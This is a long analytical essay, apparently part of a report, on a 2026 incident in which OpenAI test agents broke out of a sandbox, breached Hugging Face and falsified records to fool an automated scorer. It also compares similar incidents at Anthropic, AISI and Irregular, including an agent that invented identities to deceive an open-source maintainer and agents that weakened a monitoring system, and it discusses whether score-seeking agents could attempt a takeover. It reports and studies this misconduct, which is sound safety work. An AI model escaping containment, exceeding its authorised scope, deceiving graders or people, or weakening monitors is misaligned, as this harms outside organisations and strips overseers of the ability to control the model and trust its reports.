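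A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own machines, however badly the agent behaves, and then study the records and change the training. It can do none of this with a copy in an unknown place. Calling both cases rogue would hide the difference that matters most to whoever has to respond.

Cotra's reply, in effect, is that the first condition is the wrong test. The hidden deployment she fears most would stay inside the company, because the company has the computing power, the newest models and an ever larger share of AI research. Such agents would be evading human control on machines that their developer owns, and being able to shut them down helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until July 20.

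Her point is a good reason to drop escape from the servers as a requirement, but it does not address the other half of Hammond's distinction. Even on Cotra's account, the July agents did not try to stay hidden from people. *On the Loose*, from the think tank where Hammond works, calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", so not all of his colleagues use the word as narrowly as he does.

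Other critics accept the facts but don't find them alarming, because anyone should expect a system trained to raise a score to behave like this. Mowshowitz finds that predictability worrying. He compares the critics' response to saying that of course dragons burn down the town if nobody chains them properly, and then continuing to breed bigger dragons. If the behaviour follows predictably from the way companies train agents, it should recur as long as they train them that way. He is right that being predictable doesn't make the behaviour less worrying. But the critics may be predicting only more cheating, and showing that this would lead to a takeover requires a further argument.

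### Could an agent that only wants a high score take over?

Alignment researchers disagree about this. They distinguish a schemer, which hides its real aims during development to pursue them later, from a score-seeker, which tries to get a high score on its current task. Most of what people know about July fits a score-seeker better. Some researchers conclude that score-seekers are fairly safe, because an agent focused on its current task has no reason to plan for the long term. Others expect score-seekers to become dangerous too, though at a higher level of ability.

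An agent that cares only about getting a high score will try to seize permanent control of the scoring if that gives it a better chance of a high score than leaving people in charge. On ordinary tasks, leaving people in charge may give it a 95% chance, so it would have to be almost certain that a takeover would succeed. A schemer whose aims people would never grant might have only a 5% chance of achieving them with people in charge, so it could find a far riskier attempt worthwhile.

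This reassurance is limited because v depends on the task. When a task is impossible, v is close to zero, and the score-seeker has as little to lose as the schemer. This matches the July record, in which most of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. Making every task solvable would remove much of the agents' incentive to go past their bounds, if that were practical at OpenAI's scale.

Even people who see a danger of AI takeover worry less about score-seekers than about schemers. A score-seeker has no obvious reason to sabotage future safety research, and it is likely to leave warning signs because it doesn't mind being found out once its score is settled. It might also be an honest monitor if reporting misconduct raises its own score.

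The investigation accidentally tested this last idea. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two attacking models, analysed the transcripts and exposed a great deal of misconduct, though it understated some. This is mild evidence against the idea that copies of a model automatically side with each other, and weaker evidence about the internal research model.

Another worry is easier to defend than the forecast of a takeover, because it doesn't require agents to become more ambitious. Companies plan to use AI agents for much of their future safety research. An agent that fakes success when a task is too hard could give its developers convincing but worthless solutions, just as the July agents tried to stage convincing exploits. The developers might then rely on those solutions when they build something much more powerful.

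### What would count against each side

Neither side has published a list of observations that would change its mind, but their arguments imply some. Cotra predicts that the agents would stop being indifferent to people if people became the obstacle. A laboratory could test this in a sealed copy of the July set-up by telling the agents that human reviewers will read their transcripts, and by giving them the means to start more agents. If more capable models then left the reviewers alone and started no more agents, even on impossible tasks, that would be strong evidence against her forecast. It would also count against her forecast if agents stopped collecting general resources as soon as their tasks became solvable, because that would link the behaviour to a fault that developers can in principle repair.

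The view that this is only misbehaviour would be weaker if agents hid from people rather than from a scorer, copied their weights to outside machines or resisted being shut down. It would be especially hard to explain as cheating if agents kept unauthorised access to a system after their scores were final, because that access could no longer improve their scores.

A single documented escape of the right kind would refute the milder view, but years without one would do little to refute Cotra's, because the deployments she predicts would be hidden. Testing her view therefore depends more on deliberate experiments. The most informative subject for them is the internal research model, which OpenAI has locked away even from its own researchers. Cotra considers this a natural reaction but a mistake, and wants OpenAI to let researchers run the model again under much tighter security.

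## The view that the test and its operators were at fault

The agents could reach Hugging Face only because OpenAI's test had a way out, so Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about basic engineering doesn't depend on any theory of what the models learned in training. It is a mistake to have an agent break strong defences while relying on weak ones to contain it, even if the agent never tries to get out.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's own account. The company ran the test without its usual filters, and many of the tasks had no intended solution. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all depended on one service to install software. Until early July, many of them used the same login for it. Agents had been exploiting this arrangement since May.

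### The warnings before the restart

In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the installation service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw its agents using the service as a message board and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

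The service failed a week later, on July 4. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaw and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

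The repairs dealt with the flaw that the agents had used, but tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents still shared a service that could reach the internet, which was what had made the flaw useful. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board at the time. But the staff who handled the June 27 alert had already recognised it, so OpenAI had the most important fact ten days before it restarted the test.

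The flaw that agents used after the restart was previously unknown, so nobody could have repaired it in advance. But OpenAI was unwise to rely on the service having no other unknown flaws, because it was testing these agents for their ability to exploit software and they had just found one in this very service.

Almost all of this history comes from OpenAI, since METR's (2026) investigation focused mostly on July 7 to 13. The company's admissions of missed warnings are easier to trust than its claims about what would have prevented the intrusion.

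### What the missing safeguards would have done

Switching off the filters was reasonable in itself, because the ones on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. OpenAI is more open to criticism for putting nothing in their place. It already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on this test.

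OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran records from the incident through its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI developed its review methods further after the incident, with this behaviour in mind, so the estimates probably overstate the monitors' performance a little. An alert also helps only if somebody then stops the run, and nobody stopped the run on June 27.

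OpenAI's other comparison is more useful because it concerns what the agents try to do rather than whether anyone catches them. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its scope. It compared the light, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness from its products. A system prompt is the standing instructions that come before any task, and a harness is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. With the product versions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold.

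This is the strongest evidence for blaming the setting, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. It names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another. "Can drop" may refer to the most favourable case, and OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates. It also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

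The rates matter because OpenAI runs so many agents. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents would go after outside infrastructure under the light prompt. That is 1,000 agents, and a 100-fold drop would leave 10. Ten might be too few to keep a busy message board going, but one of them could still get out.

It is odd that a general encouragement to stay within bounds would work when the specific rule about which vulnerability to use had failed in July. Perhaps the agents treated the rule as information about the scorer, but would have treated the general instruction as something their operators wanted. Or perhaps the product harness gives agents fewer opportunities to exceed their bounds.

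People who blame the model can also accept the 100-fold figure. If a locksmith breaks into shops unless she is reminded not to, her employer should remind her, but most people would also want to know what was wrong with her.

### Does the word "rogue" excuse the company?

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI avoid blame. He takes it to imply that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and he sees no sign of that in the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, in which agents accessed Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that one was a national healthcare database in Australia. The New York Times, which Higgins quotes, reported that OpenAI had assigned the systems fairly mundane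 data collection and that they resorted to hacking techniques when they struggled to get the data from websites.

Higgins thinks OpenAI could have solved the problem by forbidding its agents to hack, and he suspects that it left that instruction out to see whether they would. The omission doesn't show this, because people also fail to forbid things they don't expect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) left a similar instruction out of its own tests, and its *Incident Report* explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed one. OpenAI had less excuse after what its agents did in May, but carelessness is still a simpler explanation than an experiment on foreign governments.

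His claim that agents broke no prohibition may hold for the government databases, but it does not fit the July intrusion, in which they knowingly worked around the rule about the vulnerability.

Higgins has a better point about responsibility. When an employee goes rogue, people usually shift some of the blame from the employer to her, because she can lose her job, pay damages or go to prison. None of this can happen to an AI agent, so nobody bears the blame that is shifted to it. Evgeny Zaretskov, group chief security officer at SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that a company that uses an agent remains accountable because it chose the system, connected it and decided what authority to give it.

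Establishing who is responsible for the July intrusion doesn't establish what caused it. OpenAI could be fully responsible whether its models went rogue in the strictest sense or any capable model would have done the same thing in that test. Only records from other tests can show whether other capable models would have done the same.

### The same behaviour in other settings

Some of those records became public because of the intrusion. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which the models broke into real organisations. AISI found its own incident while the tests were still running. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) adds details of AISI's instructions and a further case from Irregular, a company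 that tests models for AI developers. All of these incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network.

| Case | Task | Safeguards | Stated bounds | Rate, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, May 2026 | Complete a spreadsheet, or work with a protein database | Sandbox, with internet access in some runs | Unknown | Unknown |
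| Australian health database | Data collection | Unknown | Apparently no ban on hacking, according to Higgins | Unknown |
| OpenAI models tested by Irregular | Capture the flag | Reduced | A simulation, with no internet access | Unknown |
| Claude models tested by Irregular | Capture the flag | Filters off, safety training kept | A simulation, with no internet access, but no limits on where to look | 6 of 141,006 runs reviewed |
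| Several models tested by AISI | Capture the flag across three connected networks | Filters off, internet access on | Some networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but no rules for using the internet | 10 of 122 runs |

Anthropic's rate, about one run in 23,500, could be low because agents rarely go out of bounds when they can, or because they rarely have the chance. In most of those runs, the agent probably never had both an open connection and a reason to use it. AISI's rate is about 8%, but all of its agents had internet access.

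The cases at Irregular support the view that the test setup was at fault. Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about internet access, so the agents were told they had no connection when they did. In one Claude case and in the OpenAI case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website, and the models attacked the real one. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* names Meta among the companies whose models accessed real organisations during tests, and concludes that the risk is systemic across the industry. But if models from different companies go wrong in the same misconfigured environment, the environment is the most likely common cause, and several such incidents may be evidence of a single fault.

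### Agents that took real systems for a simulation

An agent that breaks into a company because it thinks the company is fictional has made a different mistake from one that knows the company is real. In the earlier example of an impossible task, an agent chose a break-in that would do 100 units of harm if c, the weight it gave each unit, was below 0.0005. Now let r be the probability that it gives to the target being real. It expects only 100r units of harm, so it goes ahead if

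rc < 0.0005.

An agent with c at 0.01, twenty times the old threshold, would refuse to attack a target it knew was real, but it would attack if it thought there was less than a 5% chance that the target was real. So we can learn little about an agent's concern for others from its attack on a target it thought was imaginary.

The false belief was reasonable at first, because the instructions said there was no internet access and security exercises often contain realistic details. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also thinks Claude would probably not have used the internet if the instructions had clearly listed what was in and out of scope.

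But an agent can also reason its way to such a belief. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, decided to win its exercise by publishing a malicious software package. Early in the run it reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. It never reconsidered, even when strangers' computers began installing the package. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

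Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish the package, including trying to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. Anthropic says that going this far was less than ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. The misleading instructions explain why Mythos 5 started with a low r, but Mythos 5 was partly responsible for r staying low.

### Agents that knew the target was real

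Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse. In four runs it struggled to reach its simulated target, found the real company with the same name and broke in. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Anthropic's explanation does not quite match its own account of the runs. It writes that when models recognised a real system and carried on, they assumed that attacking it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, r was close to 1, and the agent carried on without any such reasoning, as far as Anthropic tells us.

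An unreleased research model eventually behaved better. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and compromised one company's application. It then realised that the system belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

This model was the newest of the three, and Opus 4.7 was the oldest. Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and received its evidence at a different point. Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, also later committed most of the misconduct in AISI's tests.

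That misconduct included the most elaborate deception in any of these cases. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It studied the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

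These were real people, but AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on whether the agent knew this. An agent that thought they were scripted characters would have had a similar reason to deceive them. The July agents at OpenAI are better evidence about what agents do to real targets, because they often wrote that Hugging Face was an outside company.

### When only the model changes

AISI gave the same kind of exercise to seven models, so its figures are closer to a comparison of models. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both of them in the same run. Subtracting that run from the total number of runs with unsanctioned actions leaves nine in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds.

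| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had only one of the 10 runs that went out of bounds among the first 78. Chance alone would give it one or none about 2% of the time, which suggests a real difference between the models. But that figure depends on the runs being independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol's one out-of-bounds run also used a login that another laboratory's agent had exposed. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so the other models' nine runs may reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions.

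AISI's set-up had a fault much like OpenAI's. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. However, an impossible task cannot explain every case, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

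OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, but a model it built for long-running work often kept trying. In one internal test, that model had to improve the training of a small language model and was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark's own rules asked for results on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and posted the results there.

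The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to use GitHub, but not why it broke through a barrier to do so. OpenAI's observation about earlier models is also informal, without rates or matched tasks. Even so, a sandbox that had been adequate for earlier models was inadequate for the next generation.

### When two models change places

GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, do not rank the same way in every test, as they should if the model alone determined the behaviour. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says in Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

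AISI's results put Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order. It tested a pre-release version of Astra, with the filters off, in a complete simulation of the internet services that agents had misused in earlier incidents. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software projects in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked either model to do this.

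Part of the reversal may come from what each organisation counted. An agent completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would have completed attacks in 6.3% and about 29% of runs. The models could then have been equally willing to attack and differed only in skill. That would not make Astra safer, but AISI's figures would contradict OpenAI's claim of better alignment less sharply than they seem to.

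However, skill cannot explain the gap between Astra's two results. Astra never left its target in OpenAI's test, but it did leave its target in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs. The two tests may have used somewhat different versions of the model, but the most natural explanation is that something about AISI's exercise brought out behaviour that OpenAI's did not. A developer who measures a model in one setting may learn little about how it will act in another.

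### Outside hacking tests

Most of these agents had orders to hack something, so they might have misjudged how far the orders extended. The May training tasks help test this explanation because they had nothing to do with security. On May 12, an agent that needed an inaccessible protein database file left a note in the installation service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, two months before the intrusion, another agent looked for the same file. It had permission to use the internet, and when ordinary searches failed, it tried a Hugging Face login that a user had accidentally exposed.

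In the Australian case too, a routine search failed and the agents turned to hacking. Some much milder cases in offices follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that repeatedly read a file of passwords, as its project's instructions required. When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, the assistant collected all the settings stored on the computer, including more passwords. NordLayer, the security company that reported this, also describes an assistant that got round a company restriction, but in that case the employee had suggested the workaround.

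A case from October does not obviously involve an obstacle. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that the company does not yet have a satisfying explanation. If the agents had no difficulty with their tasks, neither a hacking exercise nor an impossible task would explain what they did.

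Such reports show that the behaviour occurs outside security tests, but not how often. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 study of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping sandboxes, faking results or covering their tracks. A list of incidents doesn't include the total number of runs, so the 44 could come from a thousand runs or a hundred million.

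The larger figure in the news is no more reliable. ITPro writes that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches. The Axios report that Higgins quotes refers instead to incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", and its sources said that some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave.

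Companies also disclose too little for outsiders to separate the model's effects from those of the setting. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 12% of them, about seven, came with the exact model and version, and 24% had a fully disclosed root cause. Manifold found that 92% of the core details about the agents' set-up, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were missing or incomplete.

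### A comparison that could decide it

The evidence for the setting as the cause includes the 100-fold drop, the shared fault at Irregular and Astra's clean record in OpenAI's own test. The evidence for the model as the cause includes the uneven results in AISI's 122 runs, the earlier models that stopped at a sandbox's limits and the agents that carried on against targets they knew were real. These facts are compatible if the behaviour usually requires both a model with the tendency and a setting that brings it out. To test this, a laboratory would have to change the model and the setting separately.

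Suppose that it trained two versions of one model, and in only one of them let cheating on broken tasks earn reward, as happened in OpenAI's training. It could then run both in a sealed copy of the July test and in a repaired one with solvable tasks, separate services and the product prompt. The results might look like this, with invented rates of going out of bounds:

| | July test | Repaired test |
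|---|---|---|
| Version rewarded for cheating | 20% | 0.2% |
| Version not rewarded for cheating | 1% | 0.1% |

If the test was the main cause, both versions should do badly in the July test and well in the repaired one. If the model was the main cause, the version rewarded for cheating should do badly in both. In the table, both versions do fairly well, except that the version rewarded for cheating does badly in the July test. Repairing the test alone would prevent 99% of the cases and changing the training alone would prevent 95%, so the 20% could not sensibly be divided between the model and the setting.

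OpenAI's 100-fold comparison covers only the upper row, and it did not fix all the faults at the same time. Nobody has published results for the lower row. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to rerun the models in similar situations and, for deeper investigations, to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes.

The experiment would need many runs. If an agent never goes out of bounds in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A laboratory might want to include or leave out each of four features of the test (solvable tasks, separate services, the product prompt and the product harness). With two versions of the model, that makes 32 combinations, or 96,000 runs. Anthropic reviewed more runs than that (141,006), but many of the July agents ran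 for days, and 96,000 runs of that length would be very expensive. Shorter runs would cost less but could miss the behaviour, because the July agents became more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they worked.

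## Disobedience, recklessness and rogue intent compared

Even if such an experiment showed exactly how much of the July behaviour came from the model and how much from the test, people could still disagree about what kind of act the intrusion was. A shopkeeper who finds an unfamiliar locksmith among his files will want to know whether she thought the shop was part of the workshop, knew it wasn't and didn't care, or had planned to rob him all along. The damage may be the same in each case, but what he expects her to do next time depends on the answer.

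| Description | The locksmith's version | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | She walks into the shop thinking it is part of the workshop | Was she unaware of the boundary? |
| Recklessness | She drills, knowing that the shop's ceiling may fall | Did she know of the risk and go ahead without a good reason? |
| Disobedience | She knows she may use only the lock, and climbs through the window | Did she understand an instruction and break it? |
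| Intended harm as a means | She breaks into the shop to read its files | Would she have held back if the act had not brought about the harm? |
| Rogue intent | She collects keys for burglaries of her own and stops the manufacturer from finding out | Did she pursue an aim nobody gave her, against the people who could stop her? |

One act can fit several rows. The locksmith who breaks into the shop for its files may also be disobeying her contract, but the one who climbs through the window disobeys without harming anyone.

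People who argue about the word "rogue" often have different rows in mind. Higgins uses it to mean something close to disobedience. Marius Hobbhahn, in Scientific American, uses it more broadly for anything far beyond what OpenAI intended, which could include even an accident. Only the last row is rogue in the strict sense.

### Means and side effects

Philosophers often explain the difference between a means and a side effect with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man instead. Most people think it is acceptable to pull the lever. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People tend to find this less acceptable, although the same number die.

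The doctrine of double effect is one explanation. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises it as the view that an act is permissible if the agent intends its good effects and does not intend its bad effects as an end or a means, and if the good outweighs the bad.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a computer scientist and a cognitive scientist, also define intention precisely enough for a computer to apply. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that result. In the ordinary trolley case, the bystander would have pulled the lever even if the man had been sure to survive, so he does not intend the death. In the loop case, he would not have pulled it if the trolley were going to miss the man, so he intends the collision. Strictly, he still does not intend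 the death, because the trolley would stop even if the man survived. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that conclusion only if the bystander can imagine the collision without the death.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, instead test whether an agent intended a result by asking what it would do if that result were certain anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payment and not the loss of the car. This doesn't excuse him, because lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that the agent knew were almost certain.

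The simple form of the test fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Suppose a break-in takes an agent 1 unit of effort, and that information about the scorer and a solution to the task are worth 3 units each. If the break-in could provide only one of them, the agent would still gain 2 units by attacking, so under the simple test it intended to get neither.

Both papers deal with this by looking for the smallest set of results that would remove the agent's reason to act. If the agent already had the information, it would still gain 2 by attacking. If it already had both results, it would only lose the unit of effort by attacking, so it intended both. The correction matters because most of the July agents whose motives the investigators analysed showed both interests.

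### Three acts from July

The July 4 outage counts as a side effect under these tests, because the agents would have sent their requests whether or not the service was going to fail. It is harder to say whether the outage was accidental or reckless, because that depends on whether any agent foresaw it. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the service.

A single agent may also have had little power to prevent the outage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an earlier measure that sets an agent's share of responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of others who would have to act differently before its own choice could change the outcome. Suppose 1,200 agents each send the same number of requests, and the service fails if at least 1,000 of them are sending. Then 200 agents would have to stop before one more could save it, so each has a share of 1/201,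 or about 0.5%. As a group they could have prevented the outage easily, but the people best placed to see the total load were at OpenAI. Recklessness may describe the company better than any agent. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that allowing it to get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, was a means to an end. Agents uploaded malicious datasets to get into the servers, and would have had no reason to do so if the uploads had not given them access. Some had only a vague idea of what they might find inside. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people say a lottery player hopes to win, not that the player intends to win. Similarly, an agent exploring without a plan intended to get in and hoped to find something useful.

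Only some of the harm was intended, however. Reading somebody's private files without permission is itself a harm, so the agents could not have read the files without causing it. Hugging Face also had to rebuild a core cluster, but that was a side effect. The agents would presumably have broken in just as readily if the company could have easily undone the damage.

The attempts to deceive the scorer were also deliberate. An agent had no reason to falsify its record unless it doubted that the scorer would accept its flag. A false pass would also have misled the people at OpenAI who read the results, but it is less clear that the agents intended this. They probably would have falsified their records even if the staff had learned the truth, as long as the pass stood, because their written reasoning about falsifying records was always about the automated scorer.

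This is a strong reason not to call the deception rogue intent, but it is only partly reassuring. A company relies on scores to know what its models can do, so false passes would weaken its control even if no agent intended it.

All of these judgements require knowing what the agent believed. Both papers use an old philosophical example in which Louis sets out to murder his uncle, drives nervously, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him in that way. Similarly, a model that attacks a real company it believes is fictional does not intend to harm a real company.

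Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not think such beliefs settle whether an agent is to blame. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone, but they would judge him by how likely he should have thought it was. Anthropic's Mythos 5 knew that publishing its malicious package was risky and dismissed the risk on poor evidence, so "reckless" describes its conduct better than "accidental".

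### An order or a price

Whether the July agents were disobedient depends on what their instructions meant. The rule to use only the intended vulnerability sounds like an order. But the warning that any other approach would fail, taken alone, only describes a consequence, just as a competition can disqualify late entries without forbidding people to send them or implying that doing so is wrong.

If the instruction meant only that using another route would earn a fail, an agent that obtained its flag that way and openly submitted it would have broken no rule. But the July agents wanted to use another route and hide this from the scorer. This is dishonest whether the instruction was a prohibition or only a warning of the result, just as a passenger who thinks of a train fare as merely a price still cheats if he travels without paying. If it was a prohibition, the agents were also disobedient.

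There is some evidence of how the agents viewed the rule. One dropped a plan to tamper with the scorer after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%. It treated the rule as one more risk to its result. Others asked whether an approach was ethical or within the scope of the task, which suggests they saw the rule as more than a risk to weigh.

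Neither reading covers the attack on Hugging Face itself, since the published summary of the instructions mentions no ban on touching other companies' servers. The attack counts as disobedience only if the agents understood an order that nobody had spelled out, as people routinely expect of one another. The agent that wrote that the user had authorised only the target server evidently did understand. An agent that never considered the question is harder to call disobedient.

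The agents also treated the message board as an authority. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that it could explore what the credentials gave access to because the board had not prohibited this. So some of the agents' apparent disobedience to OpenAI was obedience to other agents. But the agents could also treat the board's rules as a formality. One gave the others a chance to veto a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead.

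### Was the goal narrow?

Agents that risk their own runs to help strangers are awkward for the claim that each agent cared only about its own pass. Suppose an experiment lowers an agent's chance of passing by d and raises the chance of each of n other agents by g. If the agent gives another agent's pass a weight of w, where its own counts as 1, it volunteers when

wng > d.

With 500 other agents and a g of 0.01, the experiment is worth five extra passes to the group. If an agent would give up only a 1% chance of passing by volunteering, it volunteers when w is above 0.002. If it would give up a 50% chance, it volunteers only when w is above 0.1.

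Most of the July volunteers thought they could no longer pass, but the agent that calculated the odds of tampering with the scorer still expected to pass and withdrew. Agents would behave this way if they gave one another's success a weight somewhere between 0.002 and 0.1. The sacrifices therefore show that the agents gave some weight to one another's success, but it could have been very little.

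The sacrifices also don't show that the goal was broad, though they are evidence against selfishness. "As many of us as possible should pass" is as narrow a goal as "I should pass", because both give weight only to passing. Hugging Face was left exposed because nothing outside the test counted, and that can be just as true for an agent willing to give up its own run for 500 others.

The agents may have helped out of a habit of cooperation from their training. That would explain why many agents took on work with little thought about whether it would help them, and why one volunteer reasoned that "We should obey collective." Agents could act on such a habit without pursuing a goal, and it would also lead them to help with things that had nothing to do with passing.

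Alternatively, the agents may have shared the aim of passing and cared little about which of them passed. This would explain why some handed over their notes as their own runs ended, and why so many looked for a method that would work on every task. But Wijk and colleagues observed that agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, so they did not value every pass equally. In a few cases they also traded favours, which agents with fully shared aims would not need to do.

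The broadest explanation is that the agents cared about one another. Some described their actions as altruistic or fair, and one helped partly for the intellectual value of the work. If this was concern for others, it rarely extended beyond fellow agents. A model that has learned from human writing might also call a trained habit altruism because people use that word for similar behaviour.

Trained cooperation is probably the largest part of the answer, because it requires the fewest assumptions. The July records aren't enough to settle this, because nearly everything the agents asked of one another was related to passing. A laboratory could learn more by having one agent ask others for help with a task that couldn't affect anyone's score. If they helped, that would be evidence of a habit of cooperating, since agents that shared only the aim of passing would have no reason to help.

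### The objection that these words assume a mind

Higgins objects to the word "rogue", and also holds that AI cannot think for itself or act independently. He says people who write as if it could end up crediting software with hopes, desires and the ability to deceive. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who similarly advises against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems.

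Their reply is a version of the intention test that uses only behaviour. An observer makes a result certain and watches whether the system changes what it does. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still continued to the end of the level. Having the coin within reach didn't change its behaviour, so it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change its behaviour.

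Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". The model hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept trying when the user mentioned an apple instead. The conclusion that it intended the user to say "banana" does not depend on whether it experienced wanting this.

This reply has a drawback, because the test applies to anything that adapts. A thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm, so it would count as intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues say that their definition is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. They prove that the definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent makes the best choice under every change an experimenter might introduce. Language models only approximate this condition.

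Their reply justifies calling the break-in a means and the outage a side effect, but it does not show that an agent deserves blame, which is Higgins's main concern.

Ayres and Balkin, two law professors at Yale, start from a premise similar to Higgins's. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do, although liability in criminal law, copyright and free speech often depends on intention. If a law punishes only people who mean to break into a computer, and neither the company nor its software had that intent in the legal sense, using AI could shield everyone from liability.

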